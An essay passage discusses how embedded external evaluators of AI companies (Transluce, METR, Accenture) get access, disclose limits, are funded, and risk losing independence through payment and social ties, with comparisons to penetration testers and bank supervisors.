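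In return, the evaluators may disclose the limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. Transluce will list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then at least tell whether the evaluators looked and found nothing or were unable to look.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Software testers will recognize this custom, which keeps attackers from using a flaw before the repair is ready. It works better for a flaw that can be readily fixed, such as a missing check in a refund function, than for a weakness nobody knows how to fix, because then there is no obvious date to end the wait.

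Companies can give auditors access despite serious concerns about secrecy and security. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with penetration testers and financial auditors under strict terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

### Who pays, and who can say no

Inside evaluators also depend on the company in ways that an anonymous customer does not. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture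 for its evaluation, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Like an AI company's evaluators, penetration testers work for the company they test, so being paid by it doesn't by itself make an evaluation worthless. But a company that hires penetration testers mostly wants the results for itself, whereas an AI company's evaluators are also supposed to inform the public, whose interests may differ from the AI company's.

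Removing the payment solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be tactful. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from the cost of computing and the use of equipment and desks. But OpenAI approves which people Transluce may send, and the two hope to agree on a larger assessment in 2027.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center where some of those employees also work. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

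The disagreement is partly about what the evaluators are for. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A regulator can order a bank to change, but METR can't give Anthropic orders, so Gyges is right on this point. If the purpose is to tell the public what a company would otherwise keep to itself, METR doesn't need that power, but it must stay willing to publish bad news about people it sees every day.

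The experience of in-house software testers suggests a less obvious risk. After months of talking with a company's engineers, an evaluator may start to accept their explanations, including the mistaken ones. Social ties could make this more likely, but it could also happen to a stranger who listens carefully. Companies could guard against it by having a second team test from outside, with only the public product, and comparing the two teams' findings. If the company let both teams publish their findings, this would also provide some of the missing evidence about access.
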